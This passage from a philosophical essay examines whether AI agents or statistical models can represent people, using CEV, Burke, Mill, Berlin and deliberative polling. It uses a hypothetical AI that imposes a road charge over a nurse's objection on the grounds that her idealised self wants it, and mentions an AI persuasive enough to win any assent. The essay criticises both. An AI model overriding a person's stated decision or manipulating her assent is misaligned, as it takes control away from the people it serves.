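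The four models are now old, and newer ones may estimate people's interests better. But the two larger models drifted further from the delegate votes than the smaller models from the same companies, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem.

By Pitkin's standard, a trustee that votes against a person's wishes has to justify the vote in terms of that person's interests. A Republican voter whose trustee supports more immigration should get a reason that concerns her own life, and she should be able to respond to it. The model's general tendency to favour immigration doesn't count as such a reason.

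An instructed agent could use its judgement without overruling Ana. Before the vote, it might tell her that it expects the road charge to benefit her over thirty years, show her its estimates, and ask whether she still opposes it. If she does, the agent votes no. Pitkin describes a similar position in the old debate, in which representatives have some discretion but must consult their constituents before doing anything new or controversial, and then either do what the constituents want or resign. An agent that follows the extrapolated target is much nearer the trustee end, since it can act on what an idealised Ana would want even when the actual Ana objects.

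### Burke's virtual representation

For a long time, some people in Britain were said to have representatives they could not choose. In Burke's time the growing city of Birmingham elected no members of parliament, but Bristol did. According to Pitkin, Burke held that Bristol's members really represented the trading interest, which Birmingham shared, so Birmingham had virtual representation. He thought such interests were few, fixed and objective. The agricultural interest, for example, existed apart from the wishes of any particular farmer.

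Parvu (2010), in *The Avatars of virtual representation*, finds that modern versions of virtual representation drop Burke's idea of fixed interests and his belief in a natural ruling elite. They keep its central feature, the lack of an election connecting the representative to the represented.

The ministry's synthetic sample fits that description. Ana is in Birmingham's position, and the synthetic nurse that shares her age and occupation is in Bristol's. But Burke's version had a safeguard that the sample lacks. If Parliament ruined trade, Bristol's merchants would lose money too, and they could complain to the members they had elected, which could also help Birmingham. The synthetic nurse doesn't drive to work or pay the charge, so it has no losses to complain about.

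Burke didn't think virtual representation worked for everyone. In 1792 he denied that Ireland's Catholics, who had lost the right to vote, were virtually represented by the Protestants who ruled them, because the Protestants held power as their adversaries. He also believed that some landlords refused to let land to Catholics because tenants who couldn't vote couldn't help them influence elections. Lacking a vote could therefore harm people in dealings unrelated to Parliament.

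His objection gives the ministry something to check. The ministry might assume that a sample of city residents speaks for Ana, but her neighbours in the city may oppose her on this issue, because residents of the centre would get cleaner air while drivers from the edge of the city paid for it.

### James Mill and the reply to him

In 1820 the philosopher James Mill used a similar argument to justify denying most people the vote. His essay on government defended representative government, but held that anyone whose interests were certainly included in someone else's could be "struck off without inconvenience" (reprinted in Liberty Fund's *James Mill on Women and Representative Government*). He put children in this group because their parents shared their interests, and women because the interests of almost all of them were supposedly bound up with those of their fathers or husbands.

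William Thompson and Anna Wheeler, two Irish-born socialists, answered Mill with a book, *Appeal of One Half the Human Race* (1825). It appeared under Thompson's name, but he explained in his opening letter to Wheeler that he had tried to set down arguments that came from her. Duke University Libraries' *Anna Wheeler* notes that he considered the text their joint property. Thompson was speaking for a woman, as Mill thought husbands could do at elections, but he had discussed her views with her first and he credited her.

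Their reply has several parts, and a better model of women's interests would answer only some of them.

Thompson and Wheeler deny that men's and women's interests are the same. A husband in 1825 had extensive legal power over his wife and could gain from using it against her. Some women also had neither a father nor a husband, and Mill allows for this by writing "almost all". This objection depends on Mill being wrong about the facts. It would fail if an AI could work out every woman's interests correctly and men voted accordingly.

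Another part of the objection concerns security. The book's full title accuses men of keeping women in political, "and thence in civil and domestic, slavery". Women who had no political rights couldn't protect their other rights. Even if men served women's interests faithfully this year, women couldn't make them continue. Accuracy alone doesn't answer this objection, because the people who control an accurate model can stop following it. An answer would require a guarantee that they would always follow it.

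Thompson and Wheeler then argue that even a complete identity of interests would be no reason to take away one side's rights. And if a wife's interests were wholly included in her husband's, his would be wholly included in hers, so Mill could just as well have struck off the husbands.

Pitkin's definition of representation requires responsiveness to people as well as service to their interests, and it assumes that they can judge for themselves. Mill's arrangement puts adult women in the same position as children. However well it looked after them, it wouldn't represent them, because nobody would have to listen if they disagreed. This would be true even in a case that a defender of Mill might raise, where every law is exactly as a woman would have wished and this is guaranteed to continue.

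This conclusion is about what representation means, so someone who cares only about results could accept it and still prefer the arrangement. John Stuart Mill, James Mill's son, thought the results were bad too. In *The Subjection of Women*, he calls women's legal subordination "wrong itself" and one of the chief hindrances to human improvement. The first objection would hold even if the second were false.

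Ana is better off than the women Mill wanted to deny the vote, because she can still vote in the referendum and her twin votes only if she doesn't. The ministry comes closer to Mill's argument when it skips its usual consultation because, it says, the synthetic sample already covers people like her.

Suppose the sample leads the ministry to exempt night workers from the charge, which is what Ana would have asked for. The ministry has served her interest, and she may be glad. If it had guessed wrong and exempted only taxi drivers, she would have needed an opportunity to tell it about her shifts and get an answer. The consultation it skipped would have given her that opportunity.

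## Whether an idealised self speaks for the actual person

The husbands and fathers in James Mill's argument were other people, with interests of their own. The extrapolated target seems to avoid that problem, because the wishes it follows are supposed to be Ana's own, as they would be if she had more knowledge and more time to think. When the AI introduces the road charge over her protest, it appears to follow the idealised Ana's wishes over the actual Ana's. Whether the idealised Ana can speak for the actual one depends partly on how the AI derives her from the actual one.

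### How an AI would idealise someone

The AI starts with a model of the person as she is, changes it in ways meant to be improvements, and works out what the changed person would choose. Arbital lists three kinds of change: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-understanding, with some extra self-control. A man who wants revenge on a rival family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to a society. Another man, who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does it out of kindness, might stop if he saw how much of his motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them.

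Yudkowsky's Fred needs only a small change, because he would stop asking for box A if he learned that the diamond is in box B. But even here, knowing what Fred wants doesn't settle how to help him, and only some ways of helping leave the decision with him. Yudkowsky points out that a helper could advise Fred, open both boxes, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him choose wrongly so that he takes more care next time.

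Yudkowsky then makes the example much harder by supposing that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asking what code he would want an AI to run. To answer, Fred would need years of education and would have to face moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Chance events along the way could lead him to write quite different AIs. Yet some of his present wishes already apply. He wouldn't want a machine that filled the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

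In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. Most people would agree, but the AI is now taking sides in a conflict within Fred, which goes beyond correcting a mistake about the world.

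Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how far to trust such results. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain an idealised wish to the actual person, and it also grows when the steps leading to the wish are shaky. The person's actual decision is at distance zero. *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. Ana's wishes about the charge would be muddled if she would resent paying it and also resent the traffic without it. When spread and muddle are too high, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

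### The case for the idealised self

Suppose Ana votes against the charge because she read in a leaflet that it will double next year, which the leaflet's author made up. When she finds out, she will probably disown her vote. People often treat their better-informed selves as authorities on what they want, and an AI that treated Ana's better-informed self the same way could claim to be taking her side.

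Ideal-adviser theories turn this habit into an account of what is good for a person. According to the philosopher Peter Railton, something is good for her if a fully informed version of her, considering her actual situation, would want her to want it. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

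The philosopher Michael Smith gives a similar account of what people have reason to do, and one of his examples shows why the adviser must consider the actual person's situation. A man has just lost a squash match and is so angry that he might hit the winner. A perfectly calm version of him would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the angry man to leave the court because he couldn't trust himself near the winner. Likewise, an idealised Ana who would gladly pay the charge might still want the actual Ana, who earns a nurse's wages and has no night bus, to be spared it.

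Such theories appeal partly because they don't impose somebody else's values. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition that the ends by which we judge a person's life shouldn't be completely alien to her own. A standard built from Ana's own mind seems to meet that requirement, while a list of good things drawn up by experts might not.

But Railton and Smith are explaining what is good for Ana, or what she has reason to do, not who may speak for her. A doctor doesn't become Lonnie's representative by knowing that he needs clear fluids. An idealised Ana could at most help a representative work out what is in Ana's interest, and several philosophers doubt that the idealised self is a reliable guide even to that.

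### Whether a fully informed self could share or judge her life

Norlin (1995) reviews a paper in which Connie Rosati criticises full information accounts of the good. On these accounts, what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she fully grasped, in imagination as well as intellect, every way her life might go. Rosati objects that the actual person may not care what this idealised self wants for her. For example, a woman who lacks empathy might freely point out her friends' faults. Her idealised self has to empathise with her friends to grasp how much this hurts them, but the woman may not care what that more empathetic self wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of her would want it.

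Norlin replies that this objection applies only to accounts that require the adviser to know everything. Rosati might accept an account on which the adviser knows whatever the person herself is capable of knowing. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answers the related complaint that full information accounts identify people with their present motives and overlook their ideals about what kind of person to be. He counts those ideals among the motives.

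CEV similarly appeals to what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. If Ana wishes she cared more about strangers who breathe traffic fumes, an idealised Ana who does care reflects a wish the actual Ana already has. If she has no such wish, and the extra compassion is a side effect of learning vividly about other people's asthma, Rosati's objection still applies.

Rosati also doubts that one adviser could appreciate very different lives. Someone choosing between a life of close attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both might have no stable character on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible.

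Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. The blogger Gwern reconstructs his argument in *Against utilitarianism*, distinguishing two ways an adviser could learn what each life is like from the inside. She could live them one after another, but the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. Someone who tries village life after ten years in Tokyo cannot find out what it is like for a person who has never left the village. Alternatively, she could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. She would then remember judging each life from within, and the judgements might conflict.

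Gwern replies that Sobel demands an adviser who never errs, a standard that practically any moral theory would fail. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis Gwern discusses, says that a rough ranking is good enough, since people also struggle to compare ice cream flavours precisely. One commenter suggests that if some informed versions of a person prefer one life and others prefer another, the two lives may be incomparable for her.

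These replies are fairly convincing for the road charge, which would change a small part of one life, but less so for CEV's larger choices. An AI that shapes the long-term future may have to compare lives that differ far more than a villager's and a city dweller's, and a rough ranking of such lives could contain an enormous mistake that goes unnoticed.

### Why idealise at all

David Enoch asked a more basic question in his 2005 paper *Why Idealize?* In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) explains the question with Enoch's example of a watch. It makes sense to change a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a slow watch would be as correct as any other.

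Now suppose that things are good for Ana because she wants them. Her wants would then be like the watch that determines the time, and there would seem to be no reason to improve them. If improved wants are better because they are more likely to pick out what is really good for her, then what is good for her doesn't depend on her wants.

Sobel attacked full information accounts in earlier work, but he thinks there is a good reason to idealise. People can want an option under a false impression of it, and information helps them respond to it as it really is. He compares this to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have the taster cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste didn't always spoil the same flavour. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer in advance, and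 the answer still depends on what the taster likes.

This is a good defence of adding knowledge, but a weaker one of CEV's other changes. Telling Ana how the charge would affect her commute gives her a more accurate picture of the charge. Making her kinder, or modelling fifty more years of her growing up alongside everyone else, may change what she likes, in which case the AI has found out what someone with different tastes would prefer.

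Enoch's dilemma also matters for representation. If the idealised Ana is good at detecting what is already good for Ana, she is an expert on Ana's interests, and experts can be right about people without speaking for them. If instead her wishes make things good for Ana, they set a standard for serving Ana's interests, but that doesn't give her a right to answer for Ana either.

### When the order of learning decides the answer

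Ice cream testers vary the order of flavours because they assume that the taster has an underlying preference, which a bad order can obscure. Ana may have no such underlying view of the road charge.

Suppose the AI gives its model of her a year with the evidence on air pollution, then a year of conversation with other night workers. During the first year she learns how many children go to hospital with asthma when traffic is heavy, thinks of the ones she has nursed, and decides that the charge is right. When she later hears how much it would cost her colleagues, she argues for a discount but still supports the charge.

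The AI then runs the model again with the two years swapped. This time she begins with her colleagues and meets a porter who gave up his job when parking fees rose. She promises them that she won't support any charge until there is a night bus. When she reads the same evidence on pollution a year later, she accepts all of it but opposes the charge, concluding that the city should run buses and restrict lorries instead.

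Both versions of Ana know the same facts and have listened to the same people. Neither has made a logical mistake, and each can follow the other's reasoning without changing her mind.

The definition of CEV refers to what people would want if they "knew more" and "had grown up farther together", but it doesn't specify which should come first, so it doesn't settle which version counts. A page on extrapolated volition at the discussion site LessWrong distinguishes valid arguments from those that merely change a person's mind, using the person's own standards to tell them apart. Those standards would presumably exclude a spinning pattern that hypnotised Ana, but probably not a year of evidence or a year of conversation, in either order.

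Suppose the designers break both years into smaller pieces and find 100 orderings that nobody has a good reason to exclude. The modelled Ana supports the charge in 55 of them and opposes it in 45. This majority is weak grounds for reporting that the idealised Ana supports the charge. She would oppose it if six of the 55 had come out the other way, or if a designer dropped eleven of the 55 for seeming a little artificial, which would leave 45 against and 44 in favour.

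The split also depends on how the designers divide up the material. If there is one block of facts and one block of conversation, and whichever comes first decides Ana's view, she is in support in one of the two possible orderings, or 50 per cent. If the designers divide the facts into two reports, four of the six possible orderings begin with facts, so her support rises to 67 per cent. If they divide the conversation instead, it falls to 33 per cent. Her support changes in both cases even though nothing about Ana has. More computing power could make each measurement more precise, but it couldn't determine which way of dividing the material is right.

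Using a single ordering for everyone could even create false agreement. If a million people would respond just as Ana does, an AI would find a million supporters of the charge if it always started with the facts, and a million opponents if it always started with conversation. Either result could look like a settled wish.

To avoid this, an AI would have to try many orderings and treat disagreement between the results as spread. Yudkowsky says that where people's future wishes are unpredictable, CEV should leave options open and wait for their decision. Arbital gives similar advice about a man who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could work out what he would ask for once he had learned that his preferences were circular. If the answer varied wildly with how someone explained the problem to him, the helper could fall back on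 something simpler, such as letting him choose his own toppings. The equivalent for Ana would be to count her vote.

Defenders of idealisation can hope that the different versions would eventually agree. Michael Smith expects fully rational people to converge on the same desires, and the two Anas might do so after a thousand years of thought. But nobody has shown that they would, and an AI shouldn't assume it when its own runs produce different results.

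A better reply is that idealised selves needn't agree about everything to be useful. If all 100 versions of Ana want a night bus, the AI could act on that wish without choosing an ordering. It would help that the actual Ana wants one too and would say so if asked.

### Whether the idealised Ana is still Ana

The more the AI adds, the less Ana has in common with the result. An idealised Ana might recommend clearing the city's main square to build something the actual Ana has no concept of. Ana would agree if she became this person, but a changed person's approval of the change is poor evidence that it was an improvement. A sect could also turn her into someone grateful for having joined it.

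According to LessWrong, a pill that made someone want to kill people wouldn't make killing right for them, because the standard comes from the mind they have now. This rules out the changes the pill would cause, and perhaps those the sect would cause, since Ana would reject both today. It doesn't help when she has no view now about which changes would be improvements.

Yudkowsky's step-by-step method, in which each improved self guides the next improvement, is safer than jumping straight to the end, but small errors can add up. If there are 100 steps, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being a step Ana would have rejected after more thought, the chance that she would have rejected none of them is about 37 per cent. A later self might notice an earlier error, but it might also have come to like the result.

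Isaiah Berlin objected to a political version of this reasoning in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He was writing about rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want and coerce the actual people on behalf of those selves. Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were something he is not with what he actually chooses. He accepted that coercing people for their own good might sometimes benefit them, but he objected to the further claim that they had really willed it and so weren't coerced. On this view, an official might be able to defend overruling Ana for her own good, but he couldn't honestly tell her that she had chosen the charge.

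A defender of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) can correctly reply that learning which box holds the diamond doesn't turn Fred into something he is not. This suggests that Berlin's objection gets stronger the further the idealised self is from the actual person. Yudkowsky avoids the error Berlin describes because he distinguishes a person's decisions from their volitions. Someone who calls the extrapolated result Ana's vote commits that error, because they treat what she would choose under idealised conditions as what she actually chose.

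Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that nobody can represent another person's will, because a will is either the same or a different one, with nothing in between. If Ana says no and an idealised version of her says yes, then on Rousseau's view the yes expresses somebody else's will.

In its full form, this argument excludes far more than CEV. Rousseau thought it also ruled out parliaments, and wrote that the English were free only while they were electing theirs. Anyone who accepts ordinary members of parliament as representatives has to reject the full argument. A narrower version, which is easier to accept, is that a representative can decide matters on which Ana has expressed no will, but can't turn her stated no into a yes.

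Rousseau's view also only partly supports critics of idealisation. He thought that a people always wants its own good but often fails to see it, and that a citizen who loses a vote has been mistaken about the general will, the community's will for its common good. This sounds rather like coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). But Rousseau wanted citizens to discover the general will by meeting and voting in person, whereas CEV would calculate what they want without a meeting.

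### When Fred protests

Yudkowsky's rule that Fred's informed refusal settles the matter applies between people, with parents and children as a dangerous exception. He illustrates why an AI needs different precautions with a genie that warns Fred his wish is dangerous, but grants it after Fred orders it to stop talking back. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred that genie and shooting him. A machine that can carry out any order may kill Fred by obeying him, whereas a friend who defers to him usually does limited damage.

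This is a strong argument for letting the machine refuse, but it doesn't show that the machine may do what Fred has rejected. A genie that declines a fatal wish leaves Fred roughly where he was, whereas an AI that introduces the road charge against Ana's vote makes her pay for something she has rejected. Doing nothing does let children go on breathing fumes, but that is a reason to act for the children's sake, whatever an idealised Ana would want.

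Yudkowsky's other reason is that people extrapolate badly and like to interfere, and an AI might do neither. More accurate prediction would help with Fred's boxes but not with the two Anas, because even a perfect predictor would find that 55 orderings led one way and 45 the other. Somebody has to choose the orderings, and if the designers do it, their own wish to interfere in other people's lives can influence the choice.

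Under Yudkowsky's general safety rule, people also shouldn't trust the AI until they see that it works better than they do. They could test predictions that don't extrapolate far by explaining thousands of predicted wishes to those who supposedly had them and counting how many agreed. They couldn't do this for wishes that take decades to understand. A good record on the nearer predictions would be some evidence that the AI was reliable on the more distant ones, but it could still be wrong about them.

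### Three kinds of idealised wish

Distance therefore gives officials a practical way to decide what they can claim on the strength of an idealised wish.

| Idealised wish | Example | How to check it | What an official could honestly tell Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would endorse it on hearing the explanation | She opposes the charge only because of the false leaflet | Correct the leaflet and ask her | "We expect you to agree, but it's up to you" |
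| She would endorse it only after long education | She would support the charge after years of studying air pollution | Offer her the evidence, including the critics' case, and see what she thinks | "We think you would come to agree, but you don't now" |
| She could never follow it | She would want something built that she has no concept of | She has no way to check it | "We can't show you that this is your wish" |

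In the top row, the idealised self can stand in for Ana for a short time, for example if officials must act before they can reach her. Once she answers, her answer replaces the prediction. In the middle row, the prediction is a reason to give her evidence and time. Officials can use it as an argument but can't count it as her support. The charge in the case of the extrapolated target belongs in this row.

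Wishes in the bottom row can't count as Ana's support for anything, but Yudkowsky would still treat them as warnings. He imagines that our distant future selves have an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. However, many policies can be described as either introducing something or preventing a loss. The road charge introduces a new fee, but it also prevents pollution. It would be safer to ask whether a step can be reversed, since a city can repeal a charge but can't bring back a species.

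The top row also needs a safeguard, because a sufficiently persuasive AI could get Ana to agree to almost anything in an afternoon. Almost any wish would then look like one she endorses on hearing the explanation. Officials could test for this by having one copy of the AI explain the case for the charge to some residents and another copy explain the case against it to others. If nine in ten residents agreed with whichever copy they heard, their agreement would be evidence that the AI was persuasive and would reveal very little about what they wanted.

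## What earlier simulations of an informed public showed

Since the 1990s, political scientists have estimated what the public would want if it knew more about politics. Their estimates change only how much each person knows about politics, so they idealise people much less than CEV would. But they are based on real surveys, and some researchers have also informed people and then asked for their opinions again.

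Researchers tried to simulate an informed public partly because many voters know little about politics. In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, Althaus (2003) sorted respondents to a 1992 American election survey by how many of 18 political questions they got right. The top quarter averaged 15.6 correct answers and the bottom quarter 2.5. Even though abortion was a prominent issue, only 59 per cent of all respondents could say that Bill Clinton was more in favour of abortion rights than George Bush.

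This ignorance might do little harm. Voters could use shortcuts, such as a party's endorsement, to make the choice they would have made with more knowledge, or their mistakes could cancel out across a large electorate. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Bartels tested both ideas by estimating how people would have voted if they had known as much as the best-informed voters.

### Setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum

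The method needs a survey that records people's opinions, their social characteristics and their score on a test of political knowledge. From these, the researcher estimates how the chance of supporting a policy varies with knowledge and social characteristics:

$$
\Pr(\text{person } i \text{ supports it}) = F\big(a + bK_i + cD_i + d\,(K_i \times D_i)\big)
$$

$K_i$ is the person's knowledge score, from 0 to 1. $D_i$ stands for characteristics such as income, religion and occupation, and $F$ is a function that keeps the answer between 0 and 1. The researcher chooses the values of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ that best fit the survey. The last term, called an interaction, allows knowledge to be associated with more support in one social group and less in another.

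She then sets everyone's knowledge to 1, leaves their other characteristics alone, and averages the results over all $N$ people:

$$
\text{informed support} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F\big(a + b + (c+d)D_i\big)
$$

Suppose 1,000 people vote on a road charge, and they belong to two social groups.

| | Group A (600 people) | Group B (400 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are informed | 30% | 70% |
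| Support among the informed | 55% | 50% |
| Support among the uninformed | 40% | 60% |
| Actual supporters | 267 | 212 |
| Supporters if the whole group thought like its informed members | 330 | 200 |

The charge actually has 479 supporters and loses with 47.9 per cent, but in the simulation it has 530 and wins with 53 per cent.

Counting only the informed people's votes would give a different answer, about 52 per cent, because Group B would supply 280 of the 460 informed voters although it makes up only 40 per cent of the population. The simulation weights each group by its share of the population, which is its main advantage over excluding people who fail a test.

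The simulation's main weakness is that the researcher assumes the 420 uninformed people in group A would split 55 to 45 if they learned more, because the 180 informed people in the group split that way. Perhaps the informed people mostly have office jobs near a station, while many of the others work nights, as Ana does. If learning more would raise support among the 420 to only 45 per cent, the simulated total should be 488, and the charge would lose. The charge loses its majority if support among them would be below about 48 per cent.

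The survey can't settle this, because it doesn't follow anyone as they become informed. A researcher who thought of night shifts could ask about them and add the answer to the model, but there may always be another difference she hasn't thought of. People who follow politics closely may also trust experts more, or hear more from party leaders, so their opinions might differ from other people's for reasons that have little to do with the facts they know.

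The test may also not measure what people know about a particular issue, since someone can know who leads the House of Representatives and nothing about air pollution. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) replies in *The case for modelled democracy* that people who know such facts usually know a lot about politics in general, and that those who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others. This is a fair defence of using the test for national elections, but a weaker defence of using it for a road charge in one city.

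Cardiff University's *How to vote well* directs British voters to an app that estimates how they would have voted if fully informed, and presents it as a way to avoid the hard work of informing themselves. But a model of this kind gives the same estimate to any two people who enter the same details, even if one has campaigned for a policy and the other against it.

### How much knowledge seemed to change

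Bartels applied the method to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. On average, a voter's chance of choosing a given candidate differed by about 10 percentage points from what it would have been with full information. In *How smart is the American voter?*, he puts actual choices about halfway between fully informed ones and coin tosses. Many of the deviations cancelled out in the national totals, but sitting presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats did almost two points better. Bartels therefore rejected both the idea that uninformed voters choose as if they were informed and the idea that their errors cancel out, although he estimated that a fully informed electorate would have chosen the same winner in all six elections.

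Knowledge made more difference to opinions about policy. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that in Althaus's simulations, full information moved the average individual's chance of holding an opinion by 12.8 points and the public's overall support by 6.5 points. It changed the public's preference on nearly half of the questions about how government should work. The simulated public was less conservative than the real one on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on moral questions and on the proper limits of government.

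Ahlstrom-Vij ran a similar simulation of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using a 2017 survey of 2,194 people that included six knowledge questions. Support for remaining rose from 49.4 per cent among respondents to 54.5 per cent in the simulation. Removing party identity and union membership from the model raised the simulated figure to 55.7 per cent, while adding a measure of authoritarian attitudes lowered it to 51.9 per cent.

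All three versions put Remain ahead, which is some evidence that the direction of the change doesn't depend on the details of the model. But the size of the change ranged from 2.5 to 6.3 points, depending on what the modeller held fixed. Adding 2.5 points to Remain's actual 48.1 per cent would give 50.6 per cent, a lead well within the sampling error of a survey this size.

Anyone simulating an informed voter has to decide which of her traits to hold fixed and which ones knowledge might change. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that a model with too few characteristics doesn't describe any particular voter, while one that fixes all her attitudes leaves nothing for knowledge to change. He suggests averaging over a range of reasonable models. That would prevent one odd model from deciding a referendum, but people would still argue about which models were reasonable.

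### Brennan's plan to govern by the estimate

The philosopher Jason Brennan favours epistocracy, in which people who know more have more political power. Brennan (2016) described one version, a "simulated oracle", in the *Los Angeles Times*. Every citizen votes, states her policy preferences, gives her demographic details and takes a test of basic political knowledge. Statisticians then calculate what a public with the same demographics would support if it were better informed, and the government might act on those preferences instead of the actual ones.

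Brennan suggests that a country could keep politicians from rigging the test by using its existing citizenship exam or by letting voters choose the test, since they might know what makes a good voter without knowing much about trade policy. He answers the complaint that epistocracy is unequal by replying that plumbers and hairdressers must also be licensed. (A customer can usually choose another plumber, though, while everyone has to live under the government's decisions.) He accepts that any such system would face abuse, and expects it to work better in countries with high trust and little corruption.

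Another objection is that political knowledge is more common among advantaged people, so epistocracy would give them more power. Brennan thinks the simulated oracle avoids this problem, and groups A and B show that it does avoid the simplest form. But Ingham and Wiens point out that competent voters may be more likely than others to have some trait that makes them vote worse. They are criticising schemes that select voters for competence, but their point seems to apply to the simulation too. If the informed members of group A mostly own property in the centre and vote to protect its value, the model will attribute their view to everyone in the group.

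A campaign could also manipulate the estimate without changing anyone's mind. Suppose opponents of the charge find 60 uninformed people in group A who already oppose it, and teach them the answers to the test. The actual vote stays at 47.9 per cent, but group A now appears to have 240 informed members, of whom only 99, or about 41 per cent, support the charge. The estimate drops from 53 per cent to about 45 per cent. Changing the questions each time would make coaching harder, but parties would still have a strong incentive to try it.

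Ahlstrom-Vij defends a similar system, which he calls "modelled democracy". He argues that it is not epistocracy, because everyone takes part on the same terms. He answers the objection that filtering votes through a model abolishes voting by arguing that voting is valuable mainly as a way to get a government that follows people's preferences. He takes people's real political preferences to be their informed ones.

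That answer depends on the contested idea that an idealised self is entitled to overrule the actual one. Without that idea, Ana could fairly complain that she voted no and the authority counted her as roughly a 55 per cent chance of a yes. Brennan and Ahlstrom-Vij can still argue, perhaps rightly, that the system would produce better policies.

A state could get a better-informed electorate without a statistical model by informing some voters. In an enfranchisement lottery, it would choose perhaps 10,000 citizens at random, who would prepare together and then be the only people allowed to vote. Lopez Guerra (2021) defends the idea against both democrats who accept only universal suffrage and epistocrats who doubt that the lottery would produce competent voters. Deliberative polls also combine random selection with learning, but without changing anyone's right to vote.

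### Asking real people after they have learned more

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll. As What UK Thinks' *What is deliberative polling?* explains, organisers survey a random sample of the public, then invite its members to an event. Participants read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups with trained moderators, and question a panel of experts. They then answer the original questions again. Fishkin claims that their final answers show what the public would think if everyone had a good opportunity to consider the issue.

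People do change their minds at these events. In *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, Sanders (2012) analysed a three-day poll of a representative sample of EU citizens before the 2009 European elections. Compared with a control group, participants became more liberal on immigration, greener on climate change and more favourable to the EU. The control group matters because the whole public might have been moving the same way during the campaign.

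Deliberative polls have an important advantage over the regression method because they don't assume that uninformed people would think like informed ones. Instead, some uninformed people attend, learn something and give an answer. When researchers have used both methods on the same respondents, the estimates have been broadly similar, with modest changes in most totals and large ones on a minority of issues. This makes it less likely that the regression results come entirely from hidden differences between people who follow politics and people who don't.

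The polls also have weaknesses. Some of the people invited don't come, and those who do may be unusually interested or have more free time. Ana, for example, might have to give up several shifts to attend. Althaus doubts that people can become well informed in a few days, because that involves habits of thought and background knowledge that take much longer to acquire. The organisers also choose the briefing materials, and different materials might change opinions differently.

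### Lafont's objection and a reply

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont objects to letting deliberative polls and similar bodies decide policy, even if they work exactly as intended. A good random sample mirrors the public's opinions before the event, but no longer does once the participants have learned and changed their minds. Officials who adopt the participants' conclusions would therefore be asking everyone else for what Lafont calls blind deference, which means accepting a view they don't hold because of a discussion they weren't part of.

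Suppose a random sample of 200 residents is 60 per cent against the road charge before the event and 60 per cent in favour afterwards. The city as a whole is still 60 per cent against. Ana reads in the newspaper that 80 participants ended up opposing the charge, but she can't tell whether she would have been one of them. The result gives her a reason to look at the arguments again, but it hasn't changed her own view. If the ministry goes ahead, it can't claim that the public agrees.

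Fishkin's supporters can accept that the sample's opinions stop matching the public's current ones, because the poll is meant to find out how opinion would change. They can say that the participants' final answers are indicative of the public's, in Pettit's sense. They can add that selection treats people equally, since, as Fishkin and Luskin (2005) argue, everyone can have the same voting power even when only a group chosen by lot votes.

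They can also argue that the deference doesn't have to be blind. Organisers can publish the briefing materials, the questions to the experts and the participants' reasons, and another team can repeat the poll with a new sample. Ana could look for a participant who works nights and find out why she changed her mind. People already rely on juries whose deliberations they never hear. Following unconsidered opinion has a drawback too, because people who have studied an issue then have to live with a decision made by people who haven't.

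This reply gives residents good reasons to take the result seriously, but they still need a chance to reject it. British Columbia gave its voters that chance in 2005, when it held a referendum on the electoral system its citizens' assembly had proposed. About 58 per cent voted for the new system, short of the 60 per cent the government had required, so the province kept the old one. Lafont's objection applies in full when a ministry treats the poll as the public's decision, but it has much less force when people can consider the result and reject it. She welcomes such polls and assemblies when they inform public debate or help citizens challenge a policy.

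### Using AI to simulate the deliberation

In *Digital Homunculi*, Špecián notes that deliberative experiments with a few hundred participants often cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so few researchers can afford to repeat them or try many variations. He proposes running them with AI agents that imitate people, and expects the resulting data to come before human studies, complement them and sometimes even replace them. The agents would take the place of volunteers in an experiment. Špecián wants to find out faster which democratic reforms might work, and doesn't propose that agents vote on them.

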